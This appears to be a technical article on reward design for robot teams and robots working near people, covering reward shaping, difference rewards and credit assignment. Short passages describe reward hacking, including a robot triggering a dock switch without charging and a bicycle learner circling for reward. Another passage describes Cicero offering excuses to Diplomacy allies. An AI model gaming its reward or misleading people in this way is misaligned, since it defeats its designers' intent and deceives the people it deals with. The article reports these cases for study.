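# Reward design for teams of different robots and for robots that interact with people

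## What a reward function is, and why teams and people make it harder to design

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each time the machine acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to maximise the total score over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and find their way around. Reward design means writing the reward function so that a robot with a high score also does what its owner wanted. Designing rewards for a robot that works around people or other types of robots brings difficulties that don't arise when a robot works alone.

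### One robot and its reward

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot for experiments of this kind. Its *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what can happen next, such as its position, the bend of its legs and its speed. The Ant receives only part of this, as 24 numbers: the angles and speeds of its eight joints, six readings from a motion sensor in its body, and two numbers for the direction it should head in. An *action* is a target position for each of the eight joints. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the 24 numbers into an action.

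The *reward* comes from outside the robot. An overhead webcam tracks markers, and a computer works out how far the Ant has moved since the last reading in the direction it should be going:

r_t = (p_t − p_{t−1}) · u_t

Here p_t is the robot's position on the floor at time t, and u_t is a unit vector in the wanted direction. The reward is proportional to the distance the robot moves in that direction. Sideways movement adds nothing, and backward movement subtracts as much as the same distance forward would add. When the Ant leaves a circle, the vector turns to point at the centre, so the researchers don't have to carry the robot back to a starting line. With this single term, the robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour under two quite different learning algorithms.

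A learner does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The best policy has the highest expected return, which may well mean taking a low reward now to get higher rewards later.

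### Choosing a reward and shaping it

Someone has to decide what the reward measures, and that choice defines the task. In the simulated Ant that the physical one imitates, the reward has up to four terms: one for staying upright, one for forward progress, a penalty for large actions and an optional penalty for large contact forces. Lupu and colleagues kept only the forward progress term. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, groups the possible sources of reward terms into measured quantities, judgments fitted to examples, and pretrained models. Measured quantities are easy to compute in simulation, but a reward built only from them leaves out anything that wasn't measured. For example, a program can compute the distance to an object from positions, but it needs other evidence to tell whether a table is clean.

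*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives about the simplest possible reward for a robot that has to reach a goal: +10 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. This reward describes the task well, but the robot may learn slowly from it. If the robot starts by moving at random in a large building, it may take a very long time to reach the goal, and until it does, every route looks equally bad.

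*Reward shaping* adds an extra reward F for intermediate progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes shaping from replacing the reward R. Under shaping, the robot trains on R + F, but success is still measured by R alone. The guarantee described below does not cover replacing R with another reward.

The extra reward can teach a learner the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which a learner on a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and received no penalty for driving away from it. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

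Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that those slides present, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. Then pay the robot for rises in potential and charge it for falls:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the robot leaves and s′ the state it enters.

The best policy stays the same because the added rewards cancel at every state between the first and the last. On a route through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the first move adds γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) to the return. The second adds γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1) one step later, which the discount turns into γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), so the two γΦ(s_1) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and after T moves only −Φ(s_0) and γ^TΦ(s_T) remain. The second of these is zero if finishing states have zero potential, and it shrinks to zero if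 the task runs for ever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking does not change.

Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock after C. The only reward is 10 for reaching the dock, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The potentials are 2, 4 and 6 for the three cells and 0 for the dock. With shaping, a robot that drives straight from A to the dock gets 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 for its first move, 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 for its second, and 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 for its third. Discounted, these add up to 1.6 + 1.26 + 3.24 = 6.1. Without shaping, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is higher by 2, the potential of cell A.

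The table compares this route with two worse ones. Its last column shows the results of a naive scheme that gives a bonus of 4 for each move towards the dock and no penalty for moving back.

| Route from A | Return without shaping | With potential-based shaping | With the naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the dock | 8.1 | 6.1 | 18.9 |
| To B, back to A, then to the dock | 6.6 | 4.6 | 19.3 |
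| Back and forth between A and B for ever | 0 | −2 | 21.1 |

The naive bonus reverses the ranking of the routes, so the robot would earn a higher return by never reaching the dock. Potential-based shaping subtracts exactly 2 from every route's return, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It still helps the robot learn, because the first move in the right direction now earns 1.6 immediately, whereas the original reward gave no feedback until the robot reached the dock.

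The theorem covers only which policy is best, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning. Klassen points out that a good potential approximates the true value of each state, which is roughly what the robot is trying to learn. Bahrpeyma adds that a potential learned during training will not automatically be zero at the end of an episode, so the designer has to impose that. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. Designers of those robots have to judge whether the reward is sound by watching what the robots do.

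### When the reward itself is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for R. If R poorly describes what the designer wants, that policy is also poor, and good shaping helps the robot learn it faster.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. One example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. Suppose the 10 points in the corridor example come from a contact switch on the dock. A robot that nudges the switch with its bumper but never plugs itself in earns the same 10 points as one that charges.

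Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking formally by comparing a proxy reward, which the robot trains on, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. The proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can meet this condition only if one of them is constant and so gives the robot nothing to learn from, or in the trivial case where both rank every policy identically, as a reward and its potential-based version do. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. A designer can therefore hope for a proxy that is unhackable over the behaviours a robot is likely to find, but hardly for one that is unhackable over all possible behaviours.

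Learned rewards have a related weakness. A program that judges success from camera images may be accurate on every recording its makers tested, but *Physical AI* warns that it may still be unreliable once training drives the robot into situations the recordings never contained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests logging the real measure of task success separately from the training reward, which is sensible because a rising reward curve alone is weak evidence that a robot has learned its job.

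### Several robots learning at once

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment, and what happens next depends on all their actions. Four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Each robot also sees only part of the state. A robot in one aisle, for example, cannot tell what is happening in the next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that as one agent's strategy changes, so does the best strategy for the others. For example, a robot may learn to pass its partner on one side of an aisle while the partner learns to move to that same side.

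With several agents, there is generally no single best policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. A task can have several equilibria, and some may be worse than others for every agent.

Designers were shaping rewards for robot teams before anyone had worked out how shaping affects the equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention that in 1994 Matarić gave a group of mobile robots intermediate rewards while they learned to forage. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, later proved that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria. Their argument uses the same cancellation as before. When the other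 agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts one agent's return by −Φ(s_0) whatever it does, so its best response is unchanged. This is true no matter how many of the agents receive shaping.

Which equilibrium the group reaches is another matter. Shaping changes what an agent tries early on, and that changes what all the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch both agents pick one of two actions at the same moment, and the game pays 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Each version ran 100 times:

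- Without shaping, the agents settled on the matching outcome 72 per cent of the time.
- With potentials that rose towards the match, they did so every time.
- With potentials that rose towards the mismatch, they never did, and took the safe 9 instead.
- With plain bonuses that followed no potential, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, they learned to mismatch.

Even the misleading potentials could not make the agents mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. The plain bonuses changed the game itself. The percentages will not carry over to a warehouse, because they come from two agents that see the whole of a six-state game. The difference from the single robot should still hold. A bad hint only slows a single learner that is guaranteed to reach the best policy, but it can also keep several learners from ever reaching the better outcome.

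For a team, the designer must also decide which reward each robot receives. A *team reward* is one number for the whole group's performance that every member receives. It gives all the robots the same goal, but a robot that did nothing receives as much as one that did the work, so a learner has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. Working that out is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder with every robot added.

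An *individual reward* is a separate number for each robot or each type of robot. It is easier to learn from, but it can set robots against each other. Two robots rewarded separately for each parcel have good reason to race for the same one and jam the doorway. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both are better off if neither does. Agents that learned independently kept betraying each other. When agents took account of how their moves would alter the other's learning, they arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and betrays only in reply to a betrayal. Difference rewards are meant to keep the common goal while still giving each learner a clear signal. Each robot's reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that robot.

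A common way to handle each robot's partial view is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in simulation, an extra network receives every robot's observations and actions and estimates how well the team is doing. Each robot's policy uses only what that robot can sense, so the robots can run without the extra network after training. This method makes learning more stable because the extra network's input includes the partners' actions, so the effects of those actions don't look like random variation. It requires a record of observations and actions for everyone involved, including any people.

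### Robots with different bodies

A *heterogeneous team* has members that differ in body, sensors or abilities (physical heterogeneity) or in what they do (behavioural heterogeneity). A team can have either kind without the other. Identical robots can take on different roles, and a drone and a wheeled carrier can both search the same room.

When robots have different abilities, rewarding them all by the same measure favours some over others. A reward for each metre covered suits the drone and makes the carrier look idle, though the carrier may be the only one that can move the load. The designer can give each type its own reward, but then has to decide how many metres of searching are worth one delivered crate, and the robots will act on that ratio even if it was chosen carelessly. Some tasks also need particular partners. If a crate takes one robot to hold the door and another, with an arm,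 to lift, then two door-holders achieve nothing, and the reward stays at zero until the right pair turns up together. Random exploration seldom produces that pair. If waiting for a partner carries any penalty, learners are in much the same position as the agents facing the −10 and will also be drawn to the safe branch.

### People near the robot

A person near the robot is another agent who affects the result, but nobody has written down that person's reward function. A pedestrian who slows down may be giving way or reading a message, and the robot should respond differently in each case. Some researchers have robots infer a reward from what a person does, such as how they push a robot arm off its path.

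People also adapt to the machine. Meta AI's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, against humans. An expert player who worked on it recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that after a move its ally would dislike, Cicero often opened the next round by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time. Players often let this pass unless they had already heard it from Cicero several times. A robot that trains with people who never learn will be unprepared when people stop believing its excuses or stop stepping out of its way.

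A laboratory cannot train people to behave exactly as an experiment requires or reset them between attempts. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, agents trained without reward shaping needed 29,000 episodes to settle. At a minute each, that many episodes with a person would take about 20 days without a break, and the person's behaviour would change along the way. Designers therefore rely on a *human model*, the assumption built into training about how people move, choose or react. It may be a set of recorded walks, a formula or another learned policy. Because the robot earns its reward by interacting with this model, a high score may mean only that it has learned the model's quirks.

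The standard return is an expected value, so many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. *AI Finds A Way* reports that human experts in Diplomacy may keep a wide safety margin to get consistent results, while trained systems found higher expected payoffs by playing right on that margin. In a board game this loses an occasional match, but when a robot works next to a person, the designer has to penalize the rare bad outcome or rule it out by other means.

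Much of the training happens in simulation, which also creates a *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained there runs on a physical robot. The gap arises because the simulator models friction, delays, overheating motors or people slightly inaccurately, and the policy may depend on those errors.

Four questions help describe any reward for robots that work with other robots or with people: who receives it, what is it for, who measures it, and what did the designers assume about everyone else? In the Open Ant's case, one robot receives the reward for the distance it covers in a set direction, a webcam measures that distance, and no other robots or people are on the floor.

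## Foraging robots rewarded for their own contribution to the team

Foraging robots search an area for objects and carry them home. Researchers have studied foraging teams for decades, partly because success is easy to count and partly because the robots constantly get in one another's way, especially near home, where they all have to go. To reward a robot for its effect on the whole team, the designer has to measure the difference it made, which is hard to do outside a simulator.

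### Four robots collecting pucks

*Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain* (Matarić, 1997) described four wheeled robots that learned to collect pucks. Each robot could already wander, move away from the others, head home and rest. It had to learn which of these four behaviours suited each of 16 situations, so its policy was a table of 64 values. The situation depended on whether the robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether its internal clock had reached "night", the time for resting.

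Matarić used several separate reinforcement functions. A robot earned reward for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for waking up at home, and it lost reward for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. A reward given only for bringing a puck home arrives late and can credit the wrong behaviour, since a robot that wanders into home by luck with a puck in its gripper learns to wander.

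Two *progress estimators* gave feedback while a behaviour was still running. One rewarded a robot carrying a puck for moving closer to home and penalised it for moving away. The other applied when a second robot was near, and rewarded the robot for increasing the distance between them. A robot that made no progress for a set time switched to another behaviour.

Matarić compared three versions in 60 trials of 15 minutes each: a reward for deliveries alone, the event rewards, and the event rewards with progress estimators. Most trials settled after about ten minutes. The robots had trouble with delayed reward alone, even with such a small table, so she argued for adding the other signals. Changing the relative weights of the signals did not make learning faster or more stable.

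All these rewards depended on what happened to the robot itself. Giving way to a loaded robot may help the group, but it delays the yielding robot's own next reward. In a companion experiment, Matarić (1997) had four robots broadcast their rewards by radio to others nearby, so that a robot that yielded shared in the reward of the one that went ahead. In over 90 per cent of trials, all four learned to yield and to announce where they had found pucks, after 20 to 25 minutes on average. The group also collected its pucks faster. But a robot that was only nearby received the same share as one that had helped.

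### The difference reward

If z stands for what all the robots do and G(z) for the team's result, the difference reward for robot i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

*Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, by Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, uses a slightly more general form, in which the robot stays and a default action replaces the one it chose. In both forms, the second term is a *counterfactual*, a result that never happened and has to be worked out.

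Robot i's actions can't affect the second term, G(z without i). If robot i changes its action while the others keep theirs, D_i therefore changes by the same amount as G(z). This means the robot can raise D_i through its own action only by raising the team's result.

Suppose a lifter and two carriers deliver 10 items an hour. With only one carrier, the team would deliver 8, and without the lifter it would deliver none. The lifter's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10, and each carrier's is 10 − 8 = 2. A team reward would give each robot 10.

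If one carrier finds a shorter route and the team delivers 11 items, that carrier's difference reward rises from 2 to 3 and its team reward from 10 to 11, so both reflect the improvement equally well. The two rewards respond differently when another robot's performance changes. Suppose the other carrier is slower for an hour, so that the team delivers 9 items and would have delivered 7 without the first carrier. The first carrier's team reward drops by 1 although it did nothing differently, while its difference reward stays at 2. In a large team, where dozens of such changes happen at once, most of the variation in the team reward may be unrelated to what a given robot did.

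The three difference rewards add up to 14, but the team delivered only 10 items, so the rewards are incentives, not shares of the total. The *Shapley value* does give shares, by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. If the lifter can deliver nothing alone, its Shapley value is 6 and each carrier's is 2, which adds up to 10.

The guarantee covers only one robot changing its behavior at a time. A team can still get stuck when no robot can improve the result alone, even though several changing together could. The agents in Devlin and Kudenko's game could similarly settle for the safe payoff of 9.

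### Estimating a contribution with a clock

A foraging robot usually can't measure G. It can count the items at home only when it is there, and it doesn't know what robots out of sight are doing (Kaminka, 2025, *Swarms can be rational*). Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, therefore based a difference reward on time. Their robots don't communicate, but each has a clock and can sense the direction of nearby robots.

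The robots learn a single decision, namely what to do when they are about to collide. A robot picks a method from a short menu, such as backing away or heading for the most open space. It then spends some time A getting clear, the *avoidance time*, and some time P working undisturbed until the next collision. An earlier reward called the *effectiveness index* (EI) is the fraction of this cycle that the robot spends on avoidance:

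EI = A / (A + P)

A lower EI is better, so the robots learn to reduce it. At the entrance to the home area, robots on their way in should back off and let the others out. But backing off lengthens their own avoidance time, so they learn to push forward instead, and all the robots get stuck.

To connect time with deliveries, Kaminka and Douchan assume that a robot gains at a steady rate α while it works, gains nothing during avoidance, and uses up resources at a steady rate β throughout. They define the *coordination overhead* (CO) as the avoidance time of all n robots added together and divided by T, the length of the run. The team's result is then

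U = αT(n − CO) − βnT

(The paper prints 1 instead of n inside the bracket, which does not affect the argument.) Only CO depends on how the robots handle collisions, so less total avoidance time means a better result.

The next step is to treat each collision as one round of a game that all the robots play at once, with the same choices and consequences every time. Under that assumption, the team minimises CO by always making the joint choice with the lowest total EI. Total EI can therefore replace G, and its difference reward is the *aligned effectiveness index* (AEI), the total EI with robot i minus the total EI without it. It equals the robot's own EI plus a term for the avoidance time its presence adds to the others.

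"Without robot i" can mean two things. If the robot were absent from the collision, its avoidance time would be zero and the others would probably finish sooner. If it were present but stuck in avoidance for the whole cycle, it would contribute nothing and the cycle would last as long as before. Kaminka and Douchan show that these assumptions give an upper and a lower bound on AEI. They conjecture that removing one robot from a very large swarm hardly changes the length of the cycle. If so, the two versions differ by exactly 1 whatever the robot does, so they rank its actions identically.

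The robot still doesn't know how long it delayed the others, so it has to guess:

AEI ≈ (A + n_a·A_0) / (A + P)

n_a is the number of robots nearby, and A_0 is the guessed delay to each of them. Setting A_0 to zero gives EI again. The other guesses come from the robot's own record, for example its avoidance time in this collision, its average so far, or the average for its quickest method ("minimum over actions").

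Suppose pushing forward takes a robot 2 seconds and gives it 8 seconds of work before the next collision, while backing off takes 6 seconds and gives it 14. EI is 0.2 for pushing and 0.3 for backing off, so the robot learns to push. If three robots are nearby and A_0 is estimated as the minimum over actions, which is 2 seconds, the estimated AEI is (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8 for pushing and (6 + 6)/20 = 0.6 for backing off, so the robot learns to back off.

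With this guess, the extra term amounts to a fixed penalty for each collision, which favours actions followed by long stretches of undisturbed work. The estimate would not reflect the harm if pushing gave the robot an equally long stretch but trapped three others behind it.

### Experiments in a simulated warehouse and on a tabletop

Kaminka and Douchan tested these rewards in Alphabet Soup, a warehouse simulator by engineers at Kiva Systems, the robot company that Amazon bought. Its robots carry buckets of letters to stations that assemble words. The score is the number of letters placed. Most runs lasted ten minutes, and only the last 30 seconds counted.

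Twenty simulated robots chose between two versions of the same evasive move, one lasting 20 milliseconds and the other 2,000. The researchers first fixed the proportions by hand, with no learning. The swarm did best when between 30 and 50 per cent of the choices were the short move, and worst when all the robots used the same version. Robots that learned with EI also ended up with a mixture, and they beat the hand-set mixtures.

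The physical test used Krembots, cylindrical robots 10.5 cm tall, on a 150 by 80 cm table. The robots wandered until they reached one of 11 wooden stations, which counted as picking up an item, and then searched for a lit corner that served as home. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers scored the last 15 minutes. The evasive moves lasted half a second or ten seconds.

With four robots, the best swarm was uniform, with every robot using the short move. With eight, the best swarms were mixed, and one that learned with plain EI used the short move about half the time. Ordinary Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action) performed worse than the uniform swarm with four robots. A continuous-time version, which gives longer cycles more weight, nearly matched it, choosing the short move 95 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the other 5 per cent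 to forced exploration, although the stated exploration rate of 0.02 would account for 2 per cent at most.

Mixed responses are plausibly valuable because two robots in each other's way need to do different things. If both make a short move, they may well meet again immediately, while two long moves lose working time for both robots. When one makes a short move and the other a long one, the first gets through and only the second loses time. On a table with four robots, collisions are rarer and a short move is usually enough. The experiments fit this explanation but did not test it in isolation.

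Balch found in 1999 that teams of up to eight simulated foraging robots did better when the robots were all alike. Kaminka and Douchan think his robots needed diversity less because they could communicate the locations of items and home.

The evidence for mixed responses is stronger than the evidence for the aligned reward. In the simulator, plain EI beat every estimate of AEI when the robots used ordinary Q-learning. The estimate that took the minimum over actions came first only with the continuous-time algorithm. The theorem applies to the exact AEI, but the robots had only rough estimates of it. The robots also had identical bodies, so the swarms were heterogeneous only in behaviour.

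The work above treats every collision as the same kind of event. Robots that distinguish more kinds, such as head-on and from behind, need to store many more combinations. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) reduce this storage by having robots learn about each feature of a collision separately and then combine the results. So far, they have done this with simulated robots.

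### When the partner is missing

Kaminka's model applies to robots that work separately and have to stay out of each other's way. It doesn't cover jobs that need two robots at once, such as lifting a long table by both ends, and difference rewards work poorly for those jobs.

Suppose a crate needs a lifter and a carrier. If the lifter drives to the crate while no carrier is there, the team achieves nothing, and it would also have achieved nothing without the lifter. The lifter's difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as if it had driven into a corner, so the attempt doesn't teach it that going to the crate is a useful step.

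Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed a remedy called D++ in 2016. It adds n imagined partners to the real situation and pays the robot for the result they would have made possible:

D++_i(n) = [G(z with n imagined partners) − G(z)] / n

Suppose a site is worth 12 points but counts only if three rovers observe it together. A rover alone at the site has a difference reward of 0. Adding two imagined partners would raise the team's result from 0 to 12, so D++ gives the rover 12/2 = 6. Dixit and colleagues call this a "stepping stone" reward. Once two real partners arrive, each rover's difference reward is 12, which the algorithm uses because it is larger.

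This help removes the guarantee, since D++ can rise while G stays at zero. The risk is greatest for jobs that need only two robots, because the division is then by 1 and a lifter waiting alone at a crate gets the same reward as it would with a real carrier.

In the original D++, the imagined partners are copies of the robot itself. That is fine for identical rovers but useless for the lifter, because two lifters can't move the crate either. Dixit and colleagues replaced the copies with a method called Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Selection (DMCS), which learns which types of partner are worth imagining. Each robot keeps a tally of the types that have produced a stepping-stone reward. The estimated chance that type k is a useful choice is

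(c_k + α_k) / (n + Σα)

where c_k is the tally for that type, n is the number of partners imagined so far, and the α values express what the designer believed beforehand. Take three types with an α of 1 each. If nine imagined partners have all produced a reward and six of them were carriers, the estimate for carriers is 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The robot draws its partners at random from a distribution built on such tallies, so it goes on trying the less promising types now and then. It needs to, because different sites may call for different partners.

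Dixit and colleagues tested DMCS on simulated rovers whose sites required particular combinations of types. With three types, rovers trained on the team reward or the original D++ failed to learn to coordinate. DMCS performed over 40 per cent better than imagining partners of random types. In a larger test with 27 rovers, DMCS stayed ahead with up to 15 types, while the performance of the original D++ fell almost to zero after nine. When DMCS started with a strong but mistaken prior belief, the rovers never learned which partners they needed. The rovers also all moved and sensed in the same way, so a rover's type was little more than a label for checking whether a site's requirements were met, whereas a real lifter and carrier would differ in what they can do and how fast.

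Much earlier, Matarić had used a much simpler reward to teach two physical six-legged robots to push a box that was too large for either to move to the goal alone. The robots shared their sensor readings by radio and took turns choosing an action for both. After each joint action, they received nearly the same reward, which depended on whether they had moved closer to a light at the goal. Both learned the desired policy in over 85 per cent of trials, in 7.3 minutes on average. Taking turns avoided the credit problem, because the robot whose turn it was had chosen both robots' actions.

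### Learning the counterfactual from data

Computing most of the rewards above requires knowing how the team would have done in a situation that never occurred. When there is no known formula for this, a neural network can learn to estimate it. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA) (Foerster et al., 2018) trains a central network to predict the team's long-run return for any combination of actions. It then uses these predictions to compare a robot's action with the alternatives, keeping the other robots' actions fixed.

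Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that COMA estimates a needlessly difficult quantity. The long-run return depends on everyone's future behaviour, and that keeps changing as they learn. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, takes differences of the immediate reward R instead:

ΔR_i = R(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) · R(s, a with i doing b)

The sum is the average reward over all the actions b that robot i might have taken, weighted by the probability that its policy π_i assigns to b. In the lifter example, suppose one carrier is equally likely to work, which gives the team a reward of 10, or to wait, which gives the team 8. The average is 9, so the carrier gets +1 for working and −1 for waiting.

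Dr.Reinforce requires a known reward function, but a variant called Dr.ReinforceR learns one by fitting a network to the rewards the team received. Castellini and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, with teams of three and eight agents. When the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both did well with three agents and struggled with eight, while Dr.Reinforce still found good policies. When they had to chase a randomly moving prey, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce even with eight agents, and COMA learned little. So a learned reward can be nearly as good as a known one, but not reliably. The network has to be accurate for actions the agents didn't take, and it may have few examples of those.

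Some teams receive a single reward at the end of a long task, which adds the question of when the useful actions happened. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide that final reward over both time steps and agents:

r_{i,t} = w_{i,t} · w_t · R_final

The time weights w_t add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights w_{i,t} add up to 1 at each step. If the team scores 10 and a step has a time weight of 0.2, that step receives 2 points. A lifter with an agent weight of 0.6 at that step receives 1.2 of them. The agents' rewards therefore add up to the team's score, which difference rewards need not do. The network that sets the weights approximates the Shapley value, using what each agent had observed and done and how the episode ended.

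In three simulated football tasks and three combat scenarios, TAR² reached higher returns than earlier ways of dividing the reward. In the football tasks it also matched or beat rewards that gave feedback at every step. Performance dropped considerably when the researchers removed information about the final outcome. They argue that the redistribution is a form of potential-based shaping and so does not change which policies are best. The original theorem is not enough to prove this, because it covers potentials that depend on the current state, while these weights also depend on how the episode turned out.

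### What a physical team would have to know

Each method assumes that somebody has certain information while the robots learn.

| Reward | What training requires |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | The team's result, and the result without the robot |
| AEI | The robot's own times, a count of robots nearby and a guess at their delay |
| D++ with DMCS | The team's result with imagined partners, and a list of the types available |
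| COMA | The whole team's situation, actions and rewards |
| Dr.Reinforce | The reward for every action the robot might have taken |
| Dr.ReinforceR | The whole team's situation and actions, and the team's reward at each step |
| TAR² | Every robot's observations and actions for the whole task, and the final result |

A simulator can provide all of this. To find the result without a carrier, the program deletes the carrier and recomputes the score. Nobody can repeat a real hour of work with one robot missing and everything else unchanged. Researchers could remove a robot on some days and compare averages, but this reduces deliveries, and the remaining robots may change how they work.

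A swarm without communication has little choice but to use something like AEI. A warehouse has more options because its software may already log where every robot was and what it delivered, and COMA, Dr.ReinforceR and TAR² could all learn from such records. They would still be least reliable for events missing from the records. For example, if the lifter has never broken down, a network trained on the log has no direct evidence that deliveries would fall to zero without it.

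## Team rewards that make it pay for robots to take different roles

A difference reward measures one robot's contribution to the team's result, but the designer must first choose a formula for scoring that result. That choice can determine whether robots gain anything by dividing up the work. If two robots score a point for each room they search, they should split up, and if they score only when both are in the same room, they should stay together. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which formulas favour a division of labour among robots with equal abilities.

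### Scoring each task, then combining the scores

Amir and colleagues represent a team's work as a matrix A with a row for each robot and a column for each task. The entry r_ij is the *effort* that robot i puts into task j, and each row adds up to at most 1. Effort can mean, for example, a share of the robot's time or how close it is to a goal.

The reward takes two steps to compute. An *inner operator* T turns the efforts in one column into a score for that task, and an *outer operator* U combines the M task scores into the team reward:

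R(A) = U(T_1(a_1), …, T_M(a_M))

where a_j is column j of the matrix. An inner maximum scores a task by the largest effort any one robot makes, which suits a job like finding an object, since one robot can do it alone. An inner minimum suits a task that needs everyone. With an outer minimum, the team scores only as well as on its most neglected task, and with an outer maximum, only its best task counts.

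In a *homogeneous* team, all the rows of the matrix are the same. Call the best reward such a team can get R_hom, and call the best reward R_het when each robot may choose its own row. The *heterogeneity gain* is the difference:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

It can't be negative, because robots that are free to differ can also choose to act alike.

Suppose two robots have two rooms to search, and the outer operator is the minimum. The table compares two specialists, who each search one room, with two identical robots that each split their effort evenly between the rooms.

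| Team | Effort of each robot | Reward with inner maximum | Reward with inner mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Identical robots | (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the inner maximum, identical robots can't score more than 1/2. If each gives c to the first room and 1 − c to the second, the scores are c and 1 − c, and the smaller of these is at most 1/2. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1/2. For M tasks and at least as many robots, it is (M − 1)/M.

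With the inner mean, the gain disappears because a room's score depends only on the total effort it receives. The score is the same whether one robot gives all its effort or two robots give half each.

The result changes if a robot can't divide its effort. Two identical robots then have to pick the same room, so the other room scores 0, and so does the team. The specialists still score 1/2 with the inner mean and 1 with the inner maximum, so they now do better under both rewards.

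### When specialists can do better

Whether specialists have an advantage depends on how the operators respond to unevenness. If two lists of numbers have the same total, the first *majorizes* the second when its largest entry is at least as large as the second's, its two largest entries add up to at least as much as the second's two largest, and so on. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (1/2, 1/2).

A function is *Schur-convex* if making a list more uneven in this sense never lowers the function's value, and *Schur-concave* if it never raises it. Either property is strict if the value always changes unless the two lists differ only in order. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, since it equals 1 for (1, 0) and 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2). The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, since it equals 1 and about 1.41 for the same two lists. The maximum is Schur-convex and the minimum is Schur-concave.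 The mean is both, because it depends only on the total.

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for at least two robots and two tasks, with effort that robots can divide freely:

- Theorem 3.1: Suppose that every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and that the outer operator rises whenever any task score rises. Then the gain is positive, except possibly when every best homogeneous allocation puts all the robots on a single task.
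- Theorem 3.2: If every inner operator is Schur-concave, the gain is zero, whatever the outer operator.
- Theorem 3.3: Suppose that task scores are never negative, that a task with no effort scores zero, and that the scores always add up to the same constant. If the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero.

The proof of Theorem 3.1 turns identical robots into specialists without changing the total effort on any task. Suppose two identical robots each give 0.6 to one task and 0.4 to another, for totals of 1.2 and 0.8. The totals stay the same if the first robot instead gives all its effort to the first task, while the second gives 0.2 to the first task and 0.8 to the second. The robots' efforts on the first task change from (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 0.2), and their efforts on the second change from (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 0.8). Effort on each task is now more uneven, so both task scores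 rise, and so does the team reward.

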